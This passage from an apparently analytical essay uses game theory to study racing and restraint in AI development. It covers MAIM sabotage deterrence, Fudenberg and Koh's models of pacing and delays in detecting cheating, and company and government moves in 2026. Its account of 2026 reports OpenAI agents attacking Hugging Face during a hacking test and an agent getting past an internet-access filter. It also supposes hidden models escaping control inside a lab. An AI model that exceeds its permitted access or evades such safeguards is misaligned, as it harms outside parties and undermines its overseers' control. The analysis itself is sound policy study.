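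Most of this evidence was at least two years old when the preprint appeared. Two polls that asked different questions in the same year can't show a trend. The company heads who signed the statement kept building AI, which fits a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt equally well. Donald Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, another of the examples, in January 2025, and that July the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. A newer poll, from October 2025, found that 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe, but the public doesn't decide whether to race or pause.

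There is a further problem with C, which measures the cost of catastrophe relative to the value of winning. If leaders came to fear superintelligence twice as much and also to want it twice as much, C would stay where it was. To show that a pause is getting closer, one would have to show that fear was growing faster than ambition. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, their plain-language version of the argument, Roussel and colleagues concede that the threshold has probably not been crossed, since investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still value racing more. (The essay also dates the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 to February 2025, which makes the trend look fresher than it is.)

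The two governments may have different goals. Abraham and colleagues point to evidence that the United States is more focused on building the most advanced models and China on spreading AI through its economy. A country that cares mainly about adoption has less to gain from building the most advanced models first, so its payoffs would be closer to a stag hunt than its rival's. A model that gives both countries the same payoffs would leave out this difference.

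### Sabotage as a third choice

A government whose rival is racing can also try to wreck the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its strategy on this option. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

They dismiss a voluntary moratorium for two reasons. Armed forces want the same capabilities that a moratorium would treat as warning signs, such as hacking, which is the temptation of a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would also keep building because it feared the other's secret work, which is the mistrust of a stag hunt. They conclude that states will break any treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force. They also reject an American project to monopolise superintelligence because, like Katzke and Futerman, they expect China would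 act to stop it.

Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on nuclear deterrence. A state that sees a rival bidding for dominance sabotages the attempt. The state might begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and only as a last resort fire missiles at the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this already describes relations between the AI powers and no treaty is necessary, as long as everyone understands the situation. Burying data centres deep enough to protect them would take years longer and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still get in.

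Sabotage changes two of the four payoffs. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma with *c* = 1, R is 6 and P is 5. Suppose a country that holds back tries to sabotage any racer. If the sabotage succeeds, the racer gets 4 and the saboteur gets 5.5. If it fails, the racer gets 6.6 and the saboteur gets 3.4, as before.

| Chance that sabotage works | T | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 6.6 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
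| **50%** | 5.3 | 4.45 | Stag hunt; needs 44% confidence |
| **90%** | 4.26 | 5.29 | Harmony |

A threat that works more than 23 percent of the time removes the temptation to race alone, though the two sides still have to trust each other. Above 76 percent, they no longer need that trust.

All this assumes that a country sabotages only racers. If it sometimes attacks a rival that is holding back, through bad intelligence or malice, R falls too. In the middle row of the table, a 35 percent chance of getting 4 despite holding back would be enough to lower R to T and make racing worthwhile again.

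Philip Root's RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both do it, which is the outcome MAIM is supposed to prevent. Weapons that a breakthrough might make possible, repeated play and the option of striking first each make the contest less stable. Conditions for cooperation, in this case to keep the technology from spreading, appear only when Root includes risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of dangerous AI.

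Repetition probably makes things worse here because successful sabotage changes the payoffs of the next round, which violates Oye's condition for reciprocity.

The disagreement comes down to whether governments would keep sabotage in reserve. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the danger of escalation to restrain them, and they propose steps to make that more likely. Governments would agree on which acts are more serious than others, put data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified, and distinguish projects that threaten the balance from those that only serve customers. But a government that planned to race would have the strongest reason to cripple its rival first, and the rival couldn't easily tell this from a legitimate response to its own work.

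*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes stability depend on each side being able to see and damage the other's projects, and is fairly optimistic that governments could improve both abilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more worried about what happens if defences improve. If AI projects could withstand hackers and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they think would be dangerously unstable. In terms of the table, better defences lower the chance that sabotage works, and the only way to raise it again is to risk a war that would make everyone's payoffs worse. Michael Mazarr, another RAND writer, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

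MAIM also depends on verification. Hendrycks and colleagues call a moratorium toothless because nobody could check it, but a government that can't tell whether its rival is secretly building superintelligence doesn't know what to sabotage. They answer that states can spy without permission and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They also hope that AI systems could one day inspect a site and report only whether it was complying. If spies and inspectors could learn enough to make the threat work, they could also learn enough to check a treaty.

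## September 2026: restraint as a continuing choice, and how fast cheating is seen

Spies and inspectors are of little use if they report cheating only after the rival has won. Most of the models so far can't show how early they must report it, because each side chooses once, or once per round. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two AI firms can change speed whenever they like. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University finished this draft on 24 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had backed slowing down together.

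### Keeping pace with safety

Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (an all-out race). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and AI oversight institutions, rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

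The firms can therefore stay safe without stopping if they pace, which means developing exactly as fast as the threshold rises. But if they have already passed the threshold, pausing doesn't end the danger at once, because their existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

In the paper's main numerical example, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 for each unit of capability it adds and shrinks at a rate of 1 for each unit its rival adds. Firms discount the future at a rate of 3, and the safety threshold rises at a speed of 0.5.

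These numbers are enough to value each course of action. A stream of profit that starts at 1, grows at a rate of 0.5 and is discounted at a rate of 3 is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.400 in total. Each firm gets this if both pace, because each capability rises at 0.5 and profits therefore grow at 0.5 × (2 − 1). If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but a disaster may cut them off. The rate at which disasters strike, called the hazard, works like extra discounting. With a constant hazard of *h*, joint racing is worth 1 / (3 − 1 + *h*).

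The hazard in the example isn't constant. It starts at zero on the threshold and rises by about 3.2 for every unit of time that the firms race. The effective hazard turns this into one number. It is the constant hazard that would make an all-out race from the threshold worth just as much to the firms as the race they actually face. Here it is 0.9, so joint racing is worth 1 / 2.9 = 0.345. (A constant hazard of 0.9 means a 59 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time.)

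### Three ranges of danger

If both firms speed up from 0.5 to 1, each firm's profit growth rises by only 0.5, because its rival's progress cancels half the gain from its own. Both firms are therefore better off racing than pacing if the effective hazard is below 0.5. But if the rival will race in any case, the leader's profit growth rises by 2 × 0.5 = 1 when it speeds up, so the leader gains by slowing down only if the effective hazard is above 1.

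The main theorem of the paper divides the possibilities at these two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | What can last | Closest game |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.5** | Only racing | Deadlock |
| **0.5 to 1.0** | Either racing or pacing | Stag hunt |
| **Above 1.0** | Pacing, but not a race in which neither firm ever slows down | Stag hunt or harmony |

Deadlock between the firms doesn't make the race good for anyone else, because in the model a disaster costs the firms only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh say that firms that cared about the wider losses would find it easier to pace.

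With an effective hazard of 0.9, the example falls in the middle range. Suppose one firm is on the safety threshold and the other is 0.1 behind, which gives the leader about 35 percent more profit. If the leader paces, the other firm races and catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the other firm then paces too, the leader gets 0.370. If the other firm keeps racing, the leader has to race as well because it has lost its lead, and it gets 0.340. Racing from the start would have given it 0.345.

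This is a stag hunt, but an easy one. The leader risks 0.005 to gain 0.025, so it should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17 percent chance that the other firm will pace once it has caught up.

The firms can miss this chance, though. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 as soon as anyone passes the threshold, a leader that is more than 0.29 ahead, and so earns about 2.4 times as much as its rival, would rather keep its lead than wait, even if its rival were certain to pace afterwards. Two level firms that had raced past the threshold for more than about an eighth of a time unit would also prefer to go on racing, because returning to safety would mean giving up growth while still facing the hazard. A pact to pace is therefore easier to start before either firm is far ahead of its rival or far past the threshold.

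The top range isn't quite harmony, because a firm that is level with a racing rival can't remove the danger by slowing down while the rival is still past the threshold. But slowing down leaves the rival ahead, and the rival alone then determines how large the danger is. If it fears disaster enough, it will slow down for its own sake. The paper uses this reasoning to set a minimum on what a firm can expect in any equilibrium that relies only on threats the firms would carry out.

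Faster safety research favours pacing, because the firms then give up less growth by waiting for it. With the threshold rising at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows as the race goes on, since patient firms care more about the later, more dangerous stages. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change the cutoffs.

But cooperation between the firms needn't be safe for everyone else. If the discount rate and the hazard add up to less than the firm's own return on capability (they don't in this example), the firms can do better than pacing by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold. Under such an agreement, each firm lets the other go ahead because its own turn will come, and both take risks with other people's safety.

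### Leads that nobody can see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm immediately sees how capable the other is. But a company can use its newest models internally for months before releasing them. The paper therefore adds a monitoring lag, a fixed time before a new model becomes visible to the rival and starts to earn money and create danger.

A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret. Its lead over the other firm grows by 0.5 per unit of time until the other firm finds out and races in response. The threat of retaliation supported restraint in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Retaliation still hurts the cheat here, but both firms are now going as fast as they can, so the cheat never loses the lead it gained.

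Let each firm choose between two plans, to race from the start or to pace until it sees the other racing and then race for ever. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that pace get 0.400 each and two that race get 0.345 each, whatever the lag. The other two payoffs depend on the lag:

| Lag before cheating shows | Racing against a firm that paces | Pacing against a firm that races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
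| **None** | 0.345 | 0.345 | Pacing is at least as good whatever the rival does |
| **0.1** | 0.360 | 0.316 | Stag hunt; needs 42% confidence |
| **0.3** | 0.382 | 0.284 | Stag hunt; needs 77% |
| **0.5** | 0.395 | 0.269 | Stag hunt; needs 94% |
| **1** | 0.410 | 0.258 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **Never seen** | 0.417 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma |

When the lag in detecting cheating is below about 0.61, a firm that expects the other to pace does best by pacing too. Above that, it does best by cheating, even though its preferences, the technology and the danger are unchanged. An argument over whether AI companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma may therefore be a disagreement about how quickly they would catch each other cheating.

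If the firms trusted each other completely, they could tolerate a lag of at most 0.61. A firm that thought its rival had an even chance of keeping its word could tolerate a lag of only about 0.13.

The longest tolerable lag increases with the danger of racing. It is 0.09 at a constant hazard of 0.6 and 0.35 at 0.8. At 1.0 there is no limit, because racing is worth no more than pacing even if nobody ever notices. Patience also raises the limit. For a hazard of 0.9, it rises from 0.61 to 0.98 when the discount rate is 2 instead of 3. This agrees with Fearon's finding that patient states can keep a treaty despite slower monitoring.

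The length of the 0.61-unit limit in real time depends on how fast profits grow and how impatient firms are. If a firm discounts at 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 per unit makes each unit thirty years long, and the limit is about eighteen years. But then a firm racing against a rival that stood still would raise its profits by less than 7 percent a year, which is far too slow a rate for AI. If a unit is one year, the limit is about seven months and racing multiplies profits more than sevenfold in a year, but the firm gives almost no weight to anything more than a year away. The 0.61 figure therefore helps show how the limit moves, but it can't be used to set an inspection timetable.

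Because a pact is easier to keep when cheating is detected sooner, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* argues that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Its example is an "embedded evaluator", an outside body that would follow a company's work before release, such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The company gives up the option to cheat secretly and in return can expect its rival to hold back.

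In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such knowledge makes the race more dangerous, but the teams can't respond to each other's actions. When firms can respond, information also lets them punish cheating. An evaluator inside a real laboratory would probably have both effects.

Companies have asked for this kind of check. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Anthropic's condition that each laboratory joining a pause should verify "that the others have actually stopped". Lawfare expects detection to be technically difficult. Given the lag result, verification may not be enough even if it eventually succeeds.

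A weakness of this result is that hidden models create no danger in this version until the firm deploys them. If a system could escape control inside the laboratory, secret racing would be dangerous sooner. The cheating firm would then have a little more reason to hold back, but its rival would face a danger it couldn't see.

### Stopping for good

About two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had studied monitoring in a different setting, where a firm can only race or stop, and can't restart once it has stopped. They justify this last assumption in an August revision, arguing that rebuilding the teams and infrastructure may cost so much that a halt is effectively permanent. In their model, the danger comes from advancing the technology and ends as soon as both firms have stopped.

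If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race eventually ends, provided that the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. At some point a firm would stop even if it held the most optimistic belief a competitor can have, that its rival had just frozen its technology for good. It can then safely stop first, because its rival will see it and do the same. But neither firm has to stop much before then, and they always go at least as far as a monopolist would.

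In this model, delay matters when a firm is slow to notice that its rival has stopped, rather than sped up as in the September model. Until the rival notices, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues.

In their example the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1. A firm's profits rise at a rate of 0.5 with its own progress and fall at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. If both stop now, each gets 10, again in multiples of current profit. If both race forever, each gets 1.18. A firm that stops while the other never does gets 0.74. Because both firms do so much better if both stop, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival takes less than 15 units of time on average to notice, even though at 15 units the chance of noticing before disaster is only one in sixteen. If noticing takes longer than that, both firms can be stuck racing until the disaster, since racing is each firm's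 best choice while the other races.

Quick news creates a smaller temptation for each firm to stop second, so that it can pull slightly ahead before it follows. Both firms therefore overshoot the point where they would otherwise have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that, with fast enough monitoring, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

The firms may also doubt each other's rationality. Suppose each thinks that its rival might be the kind of firm that never stops, whatever happens. This is a version of Kydd's uncertainty about whether a state is a security seeker or an expansionist, and Fudenberg and Koh call the belief that the rival is rational "trust". (The August revision calls it "perceived rationality".)

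If trust is very low, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate trust, there are equilibria in which both stop at once and equilibria in which both race to disaster, as in a stag hunt. If trust is high, there is an upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race for ever. For example, that chance is at most one in four when the odds that the rival is rational are twice what they need to be.

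Better monitoring can make restraint harder here. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, rational firms can agree to stop together, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, waiting is safe enough that each firm would rather keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. If it takes less than 0.56 units, a firm gains by stopping first, because a rational rival will follow almost at once.

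A modest improvement in inspection could therefore ruin an agreement that had relied on a common date. In the example, this happens only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7 and 12 percent. Outside that range, faster news either leaves the firms able to stop together or makes it worthwhile to stop first. The effect is a reason to start a pact carefully, for instance by making both firms' halts visible at the same moment, rather than a reason to prefer worse monitoring.

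Fudenberg and Koh also considered a danger that remains after everyone has stopped, because a system that already exists may cause a disaster later. In that case only the extra danger from going further gives a firm a reason to stop. The firm compares its gain from going further, 0.5 in the example, with the hazard's growth rate divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard. With a discount rate of 0.1, a hazard of 0.1 growing at 0.2 gives 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, so the firm stops. A hazard of 0.9 growing at the same rate gives 0.2 / 1 = 0.2, so the firm carries on, because it has less left to lose. Tan's "suicide region" had a similar logic, and both suggest that an agreement could be harder to reach once the danger has become severe than it would be earlier.

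They expected that letting firms restart would change the results, since each could then threaten to resume. Those threats could prolong a race, or support an earlier halt than the firms could otherwise manage. The September model, in which firms can change speed, develops the possibility of an earlier halt.

### From two firms to two countries

The September model has only two firms, with the same payoffs. A third firm, or one that valued its own progress more than the others did, could race no matter what the others did. Both firms also know exactly how dangerous the technology is and where the safe limit lies. If one of them put the effective hazard at 0.4 instead of 0.9, it would race, because it would expect 0.417 from joint racing and only 0.400 from pacing. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment did much worse when they didn't know where the limit was, and nobody yet knows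 where it is for AI.

The model also takes the speed of safety progress as given, which simplifies the mathematics but leaves out some of what firms disagree about. If researchers needed the newest systems to learn how to make them safe, pacing might slow the threshold itself. At a safety speed of 0.2, the cutoffs would be 0.8 and 1.6, and a hazard of 0.9 would only just make pacing worthwhile. If the firms could instead pay to speed up safety research, each might leave the cost to the other, which would be another prisoner's dilemma.

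Both papers are working papers, and MIT Economics' *Working Papers* lists later drafts than those of July, August and September.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* says in a footnote that its results "might also apply to US-China AI competition". Some of the logic carries over. Two armed forces gain little by advancing together, so a rival's progress would hurt a country almost as much as its own progress helped. Raising the rival's effect in the example from 1 to nearly 2 lowers the first cutoff almost to zero, so both countries would prefer mutual pacing at nearly any level of danger. The longest tolerable lag would rise slightly, to about 0.7.

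However, the firms in the model lose only some of their profit when they fall behind, and they can always respond by racing. Aschenbrenner, Katzke and Futerman wrote about a lead that might end the contest. If a lead of 0.1 were enough to do that, a country that cheated could reach it within 0.2 units of time. Its rival would have to find out and respond before then, even though a lag of 0.61 is tolerable under the formula.

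## 2026: what companies and governments did about restraint

Fudenberg and Koh could write down their firms' payoffs. Nobody can do that for OpenAI or Beijing, so the evidence about which game they are playing has to come from what they said and did. Their statements are hard to interpret because a company in a stag hunt would call for everyone to slow down together, and so would a company in a prisoner's dilemma that hoped to break its promise while the others kept theirs. A call for joint restraint rules out little except deadlock, and even deadlock remains possible if the caller expects the terms to favour it.

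Conduct is better evidence, but it has gaps too. If a company races while its rivals race, its behavior fits both games. If it stops while its rivals race, it is in neither game for the moment, because stopping alone must be worth more to it than racing. As in the simulated races, the behavior of a company that was sure its rivals had stopped would help distinguish the two games, but no company could be sure of that in 2026.

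### Companies: conditional promises and unconditional pauses

Until February, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate, whatever its competitors did. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge committed Anthropic to act as if the game were harmony. The new policy treats S, the payoff for holding back alone, as dependent on the lead, since a company can pause for a while and still finish first only if it is far ahead.

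Anthropic evidently didn't think it was in a harmony game when the race was close. A company in either of the other two games would also have dropped the pledge. But the new condition is strange for a company in a stag hunt, which would want to know whether its rival had stopped, not how close the rival was.

Anthropic added that condition in June, when Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow down or pause together (Quartz, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes their view that a meaningful pause would need the agreement of "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". Anthropic was offering to pause if others did, and the offer required nothing of the company until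 those laboratories accepted it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before the call, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed at the end of July. It is also weak evidence, because signing it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

OpenAI and Anthropic both actually paused some of their work that summer. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic,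 which had found less severe incidents of its own, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted some tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI agent got past a filter that limited its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company responded with a much broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped a release planned for October.

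Neither company waited for a rival to stop first, so for a few weeks each was probably holding back regardless of what others did. But much of the danger fell on the company itself. A developer whose system attacks outsiders has to answer to the victims and can hardly sell the product. It holds back for the same reason that a carmaker recalls a car with bad brakes, and this doesn't show how fast it wants to move once the problem is fixed.

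The pauses show that visible accidents can change payoffs quickly. Abraham and colleagues thought restraint required both sides to see the danger and to know that the other saw it. An accident at one company gives its rivals some of that knowledge, if they believe it could have happened to them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged every leading company to act as if the accident had been its own.

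### Amodei's call and the replies

Amodei published that essay on 12 September. He proposed slowing the pace at which companies improve their models, without halting training. Companies would first give embedded evaluators employee-level access to check safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, but the later steps depended on other companies and governments.

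He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought researchers could have done little with the extra time, because AI models were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two would be very useful. In game terms, he had raised his estimate of R, the payoff to each rival when both hold back. That payoff depends on what they can do with the delay, but most game models in the literature use an assumed value for it.

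Sam Altman replied within hours that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman was reciprocating a step that slows nobody down. Companies that admit evaluators do give up secrecy, however, and a company planning to race in secret would have the most to lose. If the access is real, admitting evaluators is therefore the kind of costly signal that Kydd's theory calls for, though it would be stronger evidence of a company's honesty than of its wish to slow down.

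Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. He implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Taken at face value, his claim implies that the game is harmony, since each company will stop when it ought to. But a company that is behind might say the same thing to avoid a limit that would keep it behind. Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated progress and that the others would find it hard to catch up (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

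Joint restraint also exposed companies to legal risk. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the American law against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on the pace of development would need a waiver from this law, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Stein observed that price-fixers can share an interest that nobody else shares, and paying subscribers may well see a slowdown the same way.

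Suppose an agreement to hold back exposes each company in the stag hunt table to an expected legal cost of 0.5. R then falls from 4 to 3.5, and the critical belief rises from 67 to 80 percent. If the expected cost is more than 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even if the technology and the companies' motives stay the same. A lawsuit that quotes company heads also gives them a reason to say less to each other, and players in laboratory stag hunts did much better when they could talk. The US government could remove both obstacles by granting the waiver.

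On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Two weeks earlier, Meta's Zuckerberg had doubted the need for a joint slowdown. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It was unenforceable, and companies could comply without slowing AI development, so they could have signed it in any of the games.

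### A six-week delay

Two months later, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also wrote that he believed people could build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Because that commitment does not depend on what rivals do, it restores a little of what Anthropic gave up in February. However, a company could have serious doubts about one model and still believe that safe AI was possible in general.

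Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted stronger safeguards before training a more capable model, and that no incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic would extend the delay if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January.

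This is better evidence of restraint regardless of others than the summer pauses, because nothing had gone wrong and Anthropic set no condition for its rivals. But it is a small step. If the prize were a one-year lead, six weeks would be about a ninth of it, whereas the first step in Kydd's example, with trust at 1/3, had to be worth at least two-thirds of what came later. Smaller research runs also continued. Anthropic may also have been far enough ahead to delay with little risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race, and the February policy allows for a pause when the company has a significant lead.

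OpenAI published a proposal the same day. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios, reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, and wanted companies to prove they had safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said that week that there was no way forward without regulation. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believed that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

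Amodei now argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He had already written in September that regulation would apply to companies unwilling to cooperate. So he seems to think that at least one developer has, or might have, prisoner's dilemma payoffs. One such developer is enough to prevent voluntary restraint even if all the others are stag hunters, as in Stein's case where only one party is tempted to defect. The companies' actions in 2026 are consistent with this view but don't identify the tempted party.

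### Washington and Beijing

A law could settle the game between American companies, but the government refuses one mainly because of its game with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Donald Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said "Whoever wins AI, wins". Scott Bessent, his Treasury secretary, said of a possible Chinese lead that "Nothing else would matter".

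Both remarks sound as if the United States would race whatever China did, but Bessent's is about losing, which a stag hunter would fear too. Trump's could mean that losing would be terrible or that winning would be glorious. Bessent again spoke mostly of danger in November, when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither man said what Washington would do if it were certain that Beijing had stopped.

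Such talk matters if leaders believe it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal countries can sustain a joint pause once the cost of catastrophe reaches 1.6 if the winner takes everything, but the threshold is only 0.3 if the loser of a safe race keeps half of what the winner gets.

In September, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue".

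Bessent said before the next summit that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent reported that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, and said this had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why they could agree on it. Few leaders want a machine to start a war for them, whatever the other side's machines do. The rule is therefore close to a harmony game, and agreement on it is weak evidence that the same governments would limit what they build. If autonomous weapons did bring a decisive advantage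 in speed, the rule would become a prisoner's dilemma, and neither government could easily check whether a person had made the other's decisions.

On the same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him adding that people had to be careful with the technology's "bad elements".

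A new American rule on chips also took effect that day. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American processors through data centres in other countries, and it required licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Either a frightened government or one that wanted to dominate would issue such a rule, so Beijing could learn little from it about American intentions.

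China's statements are also ambiguous. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. In July Xi had said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. Neither statement is an offer to slow down. Global Times had attacked Amodei's September proposal as a way to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

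Sharing the technology could still make restraint easier, as in Abraham and colleagues' model, because a country that can freely use its rival's AI has less to lose by coming second. But a country that is behind would ask for sharing whatever its wider aims, and AI models that anyone can download also reach people neither government controls.

Neither government slowed its own country's developers in 2026. Governments in a stag hunt would have done the same if they distrusted each other, but so would governments in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock.

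### Which measures fit which problem

The measures people tried or proposed in 2026 suit different diagnoses of the problem. Verified information would help in a stag hunt, penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreed standard when parties want to slow down but disagree about what pace is safe.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Problem it suits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
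| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic has begun; OpenAI has pledged to match | Stag hunt between companies | A way for rivals to learn, and believe, what the evaluators see |
| White House accord | Six companies signed | Harmony | Any limit on pace |
| Government power to block training or releases | Amodei's proposal | Prisoner's dilemma between companies | A law, and any hold over China |
| Waiting periods or capability thresholds | Rival proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI | Dispute over which pace is safe | Agreement on one of them |
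| Incident channel and exchange of testing methods | The two governments have agreed in principle | Stag hunt between states | Evidence about whether either side is holding back |
| American chip controls | Washington tightened them in November | None, unless it ties them to China's conduct | An offer to lift them |

Embedded evaluators come closest to what a stag hunt requires, because they could shorten the monitoring lag. But that helps only if rivals learn what the evaluators see. If evaluators report on safety practices only to the company, or to the public a few months later, its competitors could know as little as before.

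Rivals also have to trust the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It also objects that METR, which Amodei suggested, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Even if everyone involved is scrupulous, OpenAI might discount a clean report on Anthropic from an evaluator Anthropic pays, and might hesitate to open its laboratory to people with ties to a competitor. Evaluators chosen and paid by the government would avoid much of this problem.

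The article's larger complaint is that regulation would create a cartel, because established companies can bear the burden and newcomers can't. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, also called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

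These critics have a point about motive. A profitable company might want rules for its industry out of fear, or because the rules would benefit it. Anthropic's shares began trading eleven days before Amodei's second essay, after the largest public offering in history.

But the motive behind a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good. A law that applied only to the few companies training the most capable systems would exempt most small firms, though some safety advocates think small downloadable models are dangerous too. Karpf accepts that unregulated competition is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. He objects to letting the leading company set the pace, which is a reason for someone else to write the law.

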